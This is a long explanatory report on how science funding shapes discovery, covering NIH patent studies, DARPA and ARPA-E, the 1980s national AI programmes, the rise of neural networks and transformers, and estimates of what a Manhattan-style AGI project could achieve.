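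### Following grants into patents

Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat compared basic and applied work more directly in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017). They linked more than 365,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced a paper that a patent later cited. Companies and other inventors therefore used much more of the research than the grant-holders' own patents suggest.

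A study of grants from a health agency found no consistent difference between basic and applied grants in how often patents cited the results. This is evidence against the idea that research without a practical goal is mostly useless to industry, and also against the idea that it is the main source of useful findings. Even the basic grants came from that agency, so the result may not apply to astronomy or pure mathematics. A patent may also cite a paper its inventor did not need, and the count treats a minor patent the same as one for a drug that saves thousands of lives.

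A later study by the same three economists and Joshua Graff Zivin came closer to measuring cause and effect. The NIH is divided into institutes for different diseases, each with its own budget, so one institute could sometimes fund an application while another had to reject one that was about as good. The economists used these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of research funding led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. About half of the patents that built on NIH research concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for. Judging a disease programme only by its results for that disease would therefore greatly understate its usefulness.

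In 2025 Azoulay, Li and Sampat, with Matt Clancy, asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. They identified the grants that reviewers had ranked lowest, which a smaller agency would probably have rejected, and searched for links to them in the patents of drugs approved since 2000. Very few of the patents acknowledged funding from those grants, but more than half of the drugs had at least one patent that cited research the grants had funded.

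Some of those drugs would surely have appeared anyway, because a citation does not prove that the cited work was necessary. Still, the result suggests that the NIH could not have saved the money by cutting only useless projects. This fits experts' poor record of predicting which research will succeed.

### What it costs to change scientists' direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to persuade scientists to work on a problem the government chooses. He measured how closely the wording of NIH calls for grant applications on specific topics matched that of scientists' earlier papers. He then looked at how the match and the money on offer affected who applied.

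Scientists mostly applied for grants on topics close to their existing work. Persuading them to move even slightly further away took a large increase in expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. For example, a $1.5 million grant that goes to one applicant in five is worth an expected $300,000 to each. A small increase is unlikely to persuade a scientist to learn new methods, buy new equipment and compete with specialists who have a ten-year head start.

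However, Myers also found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists than ordinary grants did, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost. So his results show that redirecting science is expensive, but not that it is wasteful. They also come from established researchers responding to ordinary calls for proposals. Students choosing their first subject are probably easier to attract, and many of the physicists at Los Alamos went because of the war.

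Public funders can also let applicants propose the problem, as the US Air Force did in a programme for small companies. In its traditional competitions, the Air Force asked for a specific technology, while in new "open" ones it invited companies to suggest anything it might find useful. In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025), Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared companies that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

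Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to win later military contracts outside the programme. Winning a traditional competition had no clear effect on either, but made a company more likely to win further awards of the same kind. The difference may be partly because the open competitions attracted younger companies that had never worked for the military. The awards were also small, and the study followed companies for only a few years. The study is good evidence that officials can define a goal too narrowly, but it offers little evidence about basic research or breakthroughs.

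### The ARPA model

The American defence research agency DARPA tries to combine public goals with freedom over how to reach them. The government founded it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and has since copied it for intelligence, energy and health. Britain has a similar agency called ARIA.

DARPA has no laboratories of its own and relies on about a hundred programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. A manager, often a scientist or engineer from a university or company, proposes a goal that seems just out of reach and has to convince the director that it is worth trying. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions for such proposals, including what is new about the approach, who would care if it worked, and what tests would show progress halfway through.

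The manager then pays several teams to try different approaches. Reviewers may give advice, but the manager decides whom to fund, visits the teams, and can move money between them or end a project early. Ending projects early makes it cheaper to take risks. Ten projects that each cost $1 million a year would cost $50 million over five years. If the manager stops seven of them after the first year, the total falls to $22 million, so the same budget can support more than twice as many attempts.

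Stopping projects early works only if the early results are informative. The Howard Hughes programme was based on the worry that good research often looks like a failure at first. A DARPA manager might well have stopped a project that would have succeeded in its eighth year. DARPA's model therefore seems best for problems where a promising idea already exists and a few years of work can show whether it is any good. In 2019, Azoulay and three other researchers similarly recommended it for technologies that are immature but have room to improve quickly.

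DARPA's supporters usually point to successes such as the first stealth aircraft and the computer network that grew into the internet. These are impressive, but like other lists of famous cases they are weak evidence, because the agency has run thousands of projects and nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with ordinary grants. DARPA also shares a department with the armed forces, which have the money to buy a new aircraft even if it has no other buyers.

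The energy agency, ARPA-E, is easier to study because the Department of Energy also funds similar research in other ways. Anna Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti (2018) compared nearly 4,000 of the department's awards from 2009 to 2015. The odds of an award leading to both a scientific paper and a patent were at least five times higher at ARPA-E than for similar awards elsewhere in the department. For example, if 2% of the other awards led to both, at least 9% of ARPA-E's would. ARPA-E's researchers seem to have produced practical inventions while still contributing to science.

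But publishing a paper or filing a patent falls well short of a breakthrough. Goldstein and other colleagues later found that startups with ARPA-E money filed patents at about twice the rate of similar clean-energy companies, but had no clear advantage in raising private money, surviving or finding a buyer. Mowery and his co-authors would have expected this of clean energy. Awards were not assigned at random in either study, so ARPA-E's managers may simply have picked better teams.

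### Can an ambitious goal be a bad guide?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that goals themselves often hinder discovery, because the steps leading to a great achievement usually do not resemble it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which earlier inventors had developed mostly for radio. Somebody in 1850 who wanted a computer would have had no reason to fund work on vacuum tubes. A funder who supports only projects that seem to lead towards the goal will therefore reject many of the steps needed to reach it.

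Their best-known evidence is an experiment with simulated robots in a maze. A computer program bred the robots over many generations, copying the more successful ones with small random changes. In one version, success meant finishing close to the exit. In the other, the program ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. It measured novelty as the average distance from a robot's finishing point, x, to the k nearest finishing points of other robots, μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>k</sub>:

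novelty of x = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, μ<sub>i</sub>)

The harder maze had a dead end near the exit. Robots rewarded for getting close to the exit went into the dead end and stayed there, because leaving it meant first moving away from the exit. They solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 for robots rewarded for novelty and 4 of 40 with random selection.

Stanley saw something similar on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. He was breeding a picture of an alien face when he noticed it was turning into a car. When researchers later gave a computer some of the site's best pictures as targets, it usually failed to reproduce them, although visitors had found those pictures without looking for them.

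A serious objection is that the maze was small and enclosed, so a search for new places would sooner or later reach the exit. Lehman and Stanley tested this by opening a gap in the outer wall. Robots could then find endless new places outside, and the search for novelty succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the search that used the goal. Science is much more like the open maze. A research project with ten choices, each with ten options, has ten billion possible combinations, which is more than any society could try.

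The experiment also tests bad measures of progress as much as it tests goals. Straight-line distance was a poor guide in a maze with a dead end. If the program had measured distance along the corridors, robots aiming for the exit would probably have found it easily. The Human Genome Project had a good measure of progress, its cost per letter of DNA, but the National Cancer Institute had nothing similar in 1971.

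Stanley and Lehman accept that goals work when the remaining steps are already known, as they think was the case for Apollo. That fits the record of crash programmes fairly well. But it is easy to say after a success that the goal was only one step away, and their argument needs a way to tell this beforehand.

Stanley and Lehman also suggest setting aside some money for proposals that divide reviewers, because review panels usually fund the proposals that nearly everyone likes, which favours safe ideas. Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that ARPA-E's managers did something similar, preferring proposals on which experts disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

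## What did large government programmes and patient research each contribute to AI?

In the 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain each ran a large programme to build more intelligent computers, but none of them led directly to today's AI. Today's AI came from neural networks, which small groups had worked on for decades, mostly with modest grants.

### Three national programmes

| Programme | Goal | Technical bet | Money and years | Result |
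|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Logic programming on about 1,000 processors working together | ¥54 billion (about $417 million), 1982–93 | Working machines, but almost no commercial use |
| Strategic Computing, United States | Machine intelligence, with military uses | Chips, parallel computers and AI software, developed together | $1 billion, 1983–93 | No general machine intelligence, but several useful parts |
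| Alvey, Britain | A more competitive computer industry | Joint research by companies and universities | £350 million, 1983–88 | More collaboration, but no revival of the industry |

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, spent three years choosing a goal for its Fifth Generation computer project. According to Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project, a committee held well over a hundred meetings and decided to build a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second (reported in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding that Ann is Carl's grandmother because she is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father.

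In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules like these and the computer searches for an answer. The project began with Prolog, a European language that tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails. This was awkward to divide among many processors, so the project's institute, ICOT, designed a new language, KL1, in which the computer commits to the first rule whose opening test succeeds. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes this as a shift of language. KL1 made parallel work easier, but programmers had to write much of the searching that Prolog did automatically.

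ICOT got its machines to work. Its largest had 512 processors, and ICOT reports that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose ideas had influenced KL1, judged that the project had reached its technological goals and shown that its approach was practical, but had not shown that it was better than others. He blamed this mainly on the applications, which the project had developed in an artificial setting and not with people who needed them. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), a MITI committee also rated the work highly as research but thought companies could not sell it within a few years.

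The Fifth Generation alarmed other governments, although the historian Colin Garvey points out that it planned no commercial products. DARPA used that alarm to win money from Congress for Strategic Computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid. New chips would make parallel computers possible, those computers would run better AI software, and the software would run a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles.

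Some parts of the pyramid succeeded. Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and the navy received and used two planning systems. But the driverless vehicle depended on computer vision, and nobody found a reliable way to turn millions of pixels into a description of a scene. Researchers also could not build a general-purpose version of the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and by the early 1990s it had quietly changed its goal from machine intelligence to fast scientific computing.

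Roland and Shiman think the programme spent its money at least as well as most government research programmes did. They think it failed because it tried to connect parts that nobody had yet invented, whereas Apollo's managers had their parts or knew how to make them.

Britain's Alvey Programme was a looser effort. Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, describes its research as "pre-competitive", meaning that rival companies could share it before developing their own products. The research included expert systems, software engineering and chip design. The government committed £200 million, according to Hansard (1984), and industry was to supply most of the rest. Alvey got companies and universities used to working together, but it didn't rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

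### Why ordinary processors won

ICOT's parallel machines lost mainly because ordinary processors improved so quickly. Furukawa's figures imply that one processor board of the final machine made about 200,000 inferences per second. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary computers, and Uchida reports that it made 3.7 million inferences per second on a machine from the American company DEC, about 18 times as many. The two figures may come from different tests, but even if the true gap was only a third as large, the standard processor would still have been about six times as fast as one of ICOT's.

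Inference speed per processor had been quadrupling every three years. At that rate, a special-purpose chip that starts out three times faster than its rivals loses its lead in less than two and a half years unless somebody redesigns it. Redesigning is expensive, and the makers of ordinary chips could spread the cost over far more customers. A $50 million redesign adds $50 to the price of each chip if a company sells a million, but $50,000 if it sells a thousand.

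Software made the problem worse. ICOT wrote its major programs in KL1 for its own machines, so nobody else could run them. It spent two more years and ¥2.6 billion moving the most important ones to standard computers. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that a path that had seemed wise in 1982 was at odds with the industry's direction ten years later.

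### What the programmes left behind

All three programmes trained people. About 30 Fifth Generation researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, according to Uchida. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) consider the spread of knowledge the project's most important benefit, though they doubt that the project is a model for others. The Fifth Generation theorem prover also settled some open problems in algebra.

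Strategic Computing produced more that people outside research could use. DART, a program that planned the movement of military supplies, is said to have saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the AI spending. Strategic Computing also supported MOSIS, a service DARPA had started earlier. MOSIS combined many researchers' chip designs on one wafer so that a university could afford to have a few chips made. Berkeley students had used it to make an early version of the processor design behind Sun's workstations. Public money for chip research therefore helped produce the ordinary computers that overtook the specialised ones.

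Neural networks had only a small place in these plans. Roland and Shiman mention a "new connectionism", modelled on the brain's connections, which influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but lost prominence before the programme ended. One of the best results from this work came from Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a van using images of the road that measured just 30 by 32 pixels.

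### The slow path of neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. To train the network, researchers show it an example, measure its error E, and change each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is how much the error changes when that weight changes a little, and η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation calculates ∂E/∂w for every weight at once by working backwards from the last layer to the first. This takes only a few times as long as running the network. Testing each weight separately would take one run per weight, or 60 million runs for a network the size of AlexNet.

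Several researchers discovered backpropagation independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the core of the method in 1970, and a few years later Paul Werbos proposed using something similar to train neural networks. It became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in Nature that networks trained this way could form useful internal descriptions of their data. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation paid for the 1986 work.

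Another important idea came from Japan, though not from the Fifth Generation programme. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratory of the broadcaster NHK, described a network that searched every part of an image for the same small patterns. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories combined this idea with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. By around 2000, machines based on the group's convolutional networks were reading more than a tenth of American cheques.

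Reading cheques was an easy case because there were only ten digits to tell apart. On harder problems, other methods usually did as well or better and were easier to use, so from the mid-1990s most researchers lost interest in neural networks. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that relies partly on public money. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation, which Hinton directed and whose members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal.

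CIFAR's programme cost less than a million dollars a year, under 1% of Strategic Computing's average annual spending. It paid mainly for meetings, summer schools and time to think, while ordinary grants covered most of the laboratory work. It probably helped most by keeping a scattered group in touch and giving students a reason to join an unfashionable field. CIFAR also helped pay for a collection of small labelled pictures, which Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky used to practise training networks.

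### How the pieces met in 2012

The other two pieces came from people who were not trying to revive neural networks. In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because she thought vision programs were learning from too few examples. Her team gathered pictures from the web and paid nearly 50,000 people online to check what was in them. ImageNet eventually contained about 14 million pictures.

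The second piece was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that companies had developed to draw video games. A game has to calculate the colours of millions of dots at once, so a GPU does many simple sums in parallel. Neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Researchers at Stanford, partly with DARPA money, had worked out how to program GPUs for other purposes. One of them, Ian Buck, joined Nvidia, which released general programming tools for its chips in 2007.

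Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton combined all this in AlexNet:

1. They took a convolutional network of the kind LeCun had used and made it far larger, with eight layers of adjustable weights.
2. They trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.
3. They divided the network between two Nvidia gaming cards, which cost about $500 each. Training took five to six days.
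4. They used simpler units that learned faster, and randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training, so that the network could not just memorise its examples.

In ImageNet's yearly contest, a program made an error on a picture if none of its five guesses was right. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet combined with several similar networks reached 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. Within two years, almost all the leading entries used such networks.

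Dan Cireşan and colleagues, at a small institute in Lugano, Switzerland, had succeeded with a similar approach before AlexNet. They began training convolutional networks on GPUs in about 2010 and found that GPUs were 10 to 60 times faster than ordinary processors. In 2011 their network won a contest for recognising German traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.54%, compared with 1.16% for people. The Toronto team knew of the Swiss work, so the two successes were not independent. But the Swiss results suggest that if Krizhevsky had chosen another subject, somebody else would probably have had a similar success on ImageNet within a year or two.

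### Did patience win, or did the prerequisites arrive?

On one reading of this history, patient research did more for AI than large government programmes. Governments spent well over a billion dollars on planned programmes based on the wrong methods, while a few stubborn researchers with small grants were right. There is much truth in this, because without people who still knew how to train neural networks, nobody would have tried one on ImageNet in 2012.

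But many other groups spent the same decades on ideas that never succeeded, including researchers who kept working on logic programming. Some of the successful work also had specific goals. Bell Laboratories wanted machines that could read cheques, and ImageNet was a large, deliberate effort to build a dataset the field lacked.

On the other reading, neural networks had to wait for computing power and data, which no AI programme of the 1980s could have bought. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rough check, the table shows how long this would have taken on some of the fastest computers of earlier years, assuming they ran at their peak or standard test speed.

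| Computer | FLOP per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP, 1983 | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | About 40 years |
| Connection Machine CM-5, 1993 | 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | About three months |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 10<sup>12</sup> | About six days |

In 1983, no amount of money would have made such a training run possible. Ten years later, one was barely possible, on a machine from a company that Strategic Computing had supported. But researchers need many runs to find a design that works, and each would have occupied one of the world's fastest computers for months.

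By 1997, however, the US government owned a computer about as fast as Krizhevsky's two gaming cards. It cost around $50 million and was built to simulate nuclear weapons. The data might have been affordable even earlier. At one minute each, scanning and labelling 1.2 million photographs would have taken 20,000 hours, or about ten weeks for 50 people. Storing them in the 1980s would have been expensive, but possible for a programme with a billion dollars.

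So the second reading is correct for the 1980s but not for the whole delay. Computing power was the missing component until the mid-1990s. After that, a government could have supplied both computing and data, and might have brought the result forward by as much as ten years. But it would have had to choose neural networks when most experts preferred other methods. A funder who asked a typical panel of experts in 2000 would probably have built a large programme around something else, as MITI did in 1982.

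### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available computers and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors carry out instructions mostly one after another, which suited rule-based programs. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, so they looked worse than they were until spending by gamers had funded graphics chips that did this well.

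GPUs could greatly reduce the hardware needed to train a large neural network. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with about a billion connections, which learned to detect cats from unlabelled images. The next year, researchers at Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of similar size on three computers with GPUs.

The Fifth Generation doesn't fit Hooker's argument well. Its researchers didn't have to rely on luck for suitable hardware, because they built their own for logic programming. Their programs ran well on it, but the researchers didn't show that their approach was better than others. Suitable hardware lets researchers show that an idea works, but they must also find problems on which it beats the alternatives. Logic programs needed people to write down the rules, and nobody knew how to do that for tasks such as recognising a cat.

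Hooker also worries about ideas that don't suit today's hardware. Since 2012 companies have designed chips for neural networks, which makes those networks cheaper to run and other approaches relatively more expensive to try. A better method may already exist but look unpromising because it runs poorly on GPUs.

### From the transformer to large language models

The next major advance owed much to this hardware. Until 2017 most neural networks for language processed a sentence one word at a time, so even a powerful GPU had to finish one word before starting the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a text at once during training.

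It does this with a calculation called attention, which Bengio's group in Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014 as an addition to the older networks. The transformer turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query for what it is looking for, a key for what it offers, and a value for the information it carries. It compares every query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

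attention = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the model might put most of the weight for "it" on "cat". The calculation is mostly multiplying tables together, which GPUs do well.

This breakthrough also needed little computing. The largest model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and set a record for translating English into German. Google contributed mostly by paying skilled people and giving them good equipment, much as Bell Laboratories had done for LeCun.

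Larger sums began to matter when researchers learned what they could buy. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained many transformers of different sizes to predict the next piece of a text. When they chose the model's size well, the prediction error, L, fell steadily as the training compute, C, rose:

L is proportional to C<sup>−0.05</sup>

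Ten times as much compute cut a language model's prediction error by about 11%, and this pattern held as compute grew by several factors of ten. Later work revised how to divide compute between larger models and more text, but the main finding still stood. Small improvements in prediction also brought abilities that smaller models lacked, such as translating or answering questions after seeing only a few examples.

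OpenAI received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019 and released GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, in 2020. Training it took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly 600,000 times as much as AlexNet, and probably cost several million dollars, which no university group could easily have paid. By then, a funder could use earlier results to estimate how much a larger model would improve. MITI could not make a similar estimate for logic programming in 1982.

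## Could a Manhattan-style project speed up the development of advanced AI?

By 2024, researchers could predict fairly well how much a language model would improve with more computing power, and some people wanted the US government to buy that computing power on a wartime scale. The best-known call came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose twelve members advise Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI).

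### What the Commission asked for

The Commission asked Congress to give the government the authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American defence supply system, for the supplies AI companies need. A company that receives a DX-rated order must fill it before its ordinary orders.

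The proposal lacked most of what defines a crash programme. It gave no budget, deadline or lead agency, and Martina and Tong (2024) noted in Reuters that it included no specific investment strategy. Its goal was also unclear. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that did all intellectual work as well as an ordinary professional would meet the first standard but not the second, so the government and its contractors could disagree for years about whether the project had succeeded.

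The Commission's main reason for hurrying was China. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". A freelance journalist replied in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the evidence for this was "threadbare". More recent work also gives his claim little support. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The Commission's own research paper, *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models that factories, logistics networks and robot makers can use cheaply.

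In 2025 the Commission's first recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. But by then others were also comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The Energy Department's later Genesis Mission mainly aims to use AI in other sciences.

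### The runway test

A crash programme for AGI is more likely to work if most of the remaining problems are engineering problems. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) proposes a way to judge this. It describes a field as on the "runway" once researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide what remains into well-defined problems. With a very large budget, they could then finish the work within a few years.

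Levin and Maas give nuclear physics in 1932 as an example of starting too early. The United States could have spent 40% of its national output on military uses of the subject and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. They say such a problem has a small "surface area", meaning that few people can usefully work on it at once. By 1942 the surface area was much larger. For example, one team could separate uranium while another independently studied explosives.

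They saw three possibilities for AGI:

- Researchers are still approaching the runway and need more basic discoveries.
- They are already on it, because making existing systems much larger will be enough.
- There is no runway, because one cheap and unexpected discovery will suddenly turn existing computers into AGI.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought it most likely that nobody could yet make a convincing case that AGI was close. No AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent over $10 billion a year on research. Levin and Maas reasoned that those companies would have funded an AGI project if anyone had been able to make such a case.

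They suggested six signals to watch. The table gives a rough reading of each in late 2026.

| Signal | A crash programme looks better if | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | Researchers agree on a list that would add up to AGI | No agreed list |
| Predictable returns | They can calculate what more computing or data will bring | Yes for some measures, but not for AGI itself |
| Need for capital | Progress depends on equipment more than on rare insights | Largely true, but experts dispute how far |
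| Parallel work | Several approaches could get around an obstacle | Several companies are trying, often with similar methods |
| Fast feedback | Researchers quickly learn whether an idea works | Quick for small experiments, months for the largest training runs |
| Behaviour of insiders | Well-informed companies or governments start spending far more | Very strong |

AI now looks much closer than it did in 2020 to the point where a Manhattan-style project could speed up its development. The strongest sign is how much companies are spending, but this is easy to misread. They already sell AI to a very large number of customers, so buying much of their equipment would make sense even if AGI were far away. They could also be wrong to think that a large project would work now, a mistake Levin and Maas think DARPA made with Strategic Computing.

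### Which differences from the bomb still matter?

In 2019 Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that comparing AI development to the atomic bomb project was misleading. They pointed to differences in money, scientific knowledge, the clarity of the goal, the concentration of experts and the sense of urgency.

AI development no longer has less money than the Manhattan Project did. Martin and Halina found no government AI strategy with more than about $2 billion in funding, a small fraction of the bomb's cost in modern prices. But in 2026 Amazon alone planned capital spending of about $220 billion.

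Physicists understood fission before the army took over the bomb project, while nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. This difference matters less than it seemed to, because AI companies have built systems that do a great deal of expert work by training larger networks and measuring what they can do. But a measured trend can stop, and without a theory it is hard to predict when.

The goal of such a project would be much less clear than it was for the bomb. Everybody who saw the first nuclear test knew that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, but researchers do not agree on a test for AGI. A government could avoid this problem by choosing a narrower goal, such as an AI that can run a research laboratory without help, but it would then have to decide whether that was what it wanted.

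The United States also had an unusual concentration of physicists in 1942, because many of Europe's best had fled there. The war gave them a reason to work on the same project. Today's leading AI researchers work for competing companies that pay them extremely well. A government could hire some of them or put their employers under contract, but it would struggle to move them all to one laboratory in peacetime.

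Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. That fear turned out to be largely mistaken, but it still sped up the work, so a belief about a rival can produce a crash programme even if it is false. Some American officials now talk about China in a similar way.

Martin and Halina found one strong similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI development. The scientists who built the bomb had little say in what happened to it. A group of them in Chicago urged the government not to use it in the war, but the government used it twice.

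### What would the money buy?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, made the most detailed public estimate of what a national project could do. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) assumed that the US government would start the project, pool the computing that private companies own, and spend as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share was 0.4%, which would be about $122 billion a year in 2025, and Apollo's was 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

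They first worked out what three years of the larger budget would buy:

1. About 80% of the money goes on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar buys 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> calculations per second. Chips improve by 30% a year for the same price, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3<sup>2</sup>, or about 4 times as much as the first year alone.
3. The chips run twice as fast with less precise numbers, but in practice reach only 40% of their maximum speed.
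4. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

Multiplying these together gives:

0.8 × 4 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP

As a check, they projected the sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. If its sales kept growing as before, a project that took over most of the AI chips in the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, a standard AI chip of the time. Running them for 100 days would provide about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Their main estimate, 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and 500 times that of the largest training run known in mid-2025.

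The training compute of the largest models had been growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take about four and a half years, until some time in 2029. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would therefore save a little under two years; Berg and Ho estimated about two. They thought that pooling existing computers alone would save about one year, because the largest project would have four to five times as much computing power as it otherwise would.

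Electricity could be an obstacle. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity across the country in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority, as the Manhattan Project had for scarce materials. Berg and Ho thought the generating equipment might cost only about $8 billion.

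The estimate of the project's power needs may be too low. It seems to be based on the assumption that a chip working at 40% of its maximum speed also uses 40% of its maximum power, but real chips usually use more. If they used 80% of their maximum power, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, well above the new gas capacity planned for that year.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out some important difficulties. Buying so many chips at once would raise their price. If a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, prompted the project, the supply might collapse just when the government wanted more.

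The two-year gain is in computing power, and nobody knows how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. At the old rate, compute grows 16-fold in two years. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, 16 times as much compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 13%. Researchers have no formula for converting that reduction into progress towards AGI.

### Companies have already passed that budget

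Since Berg and Ho's estimate, companies have raised their spending far above the budget it assumed for the government. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans total about $740 billion. If American output is about $32 trillion, that is 2.3% of it, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and almost three times Apollo's.

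The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI development. The $740 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and some of the data centres are in other countries. Much of the AI equipment serves customers rather than training new models. But the total leaves out other large builders, such as Oracle. Even if only half of the money was spent on AI in the United States, it would be about 1.2% of national output, or three times the Manhattan Project's share.

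An extra government budget would therefore matter much less than it would have a few years ago. Adding $244 billion a year to $740 billion would increase the total by a third. If compute rose in proportion and had otherwise been growing fourfold each year, it would reach a given level about two and a half months sooner. With the smaller budget of $122 billion, the gain would be between five and six weeks. Both gains could be smaller, because chip factories that are already full cannot quickly produce more, and some of the extra money would go into higher prices.

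However, private spending could fall if investors lost confidence. Government chip purchases would make more difference during such a slump than during a boom.

### What could a government do that companies can't?

Pooling computers would probably help more than adding money. If five companies each own a fifth of the chips, none can attempt a training run as large as all five could together. The companies also keep their methods secret, so each may spend months on an idea that a rival has already found useless. Researchers in a single project could tell each other which ideas had failed.

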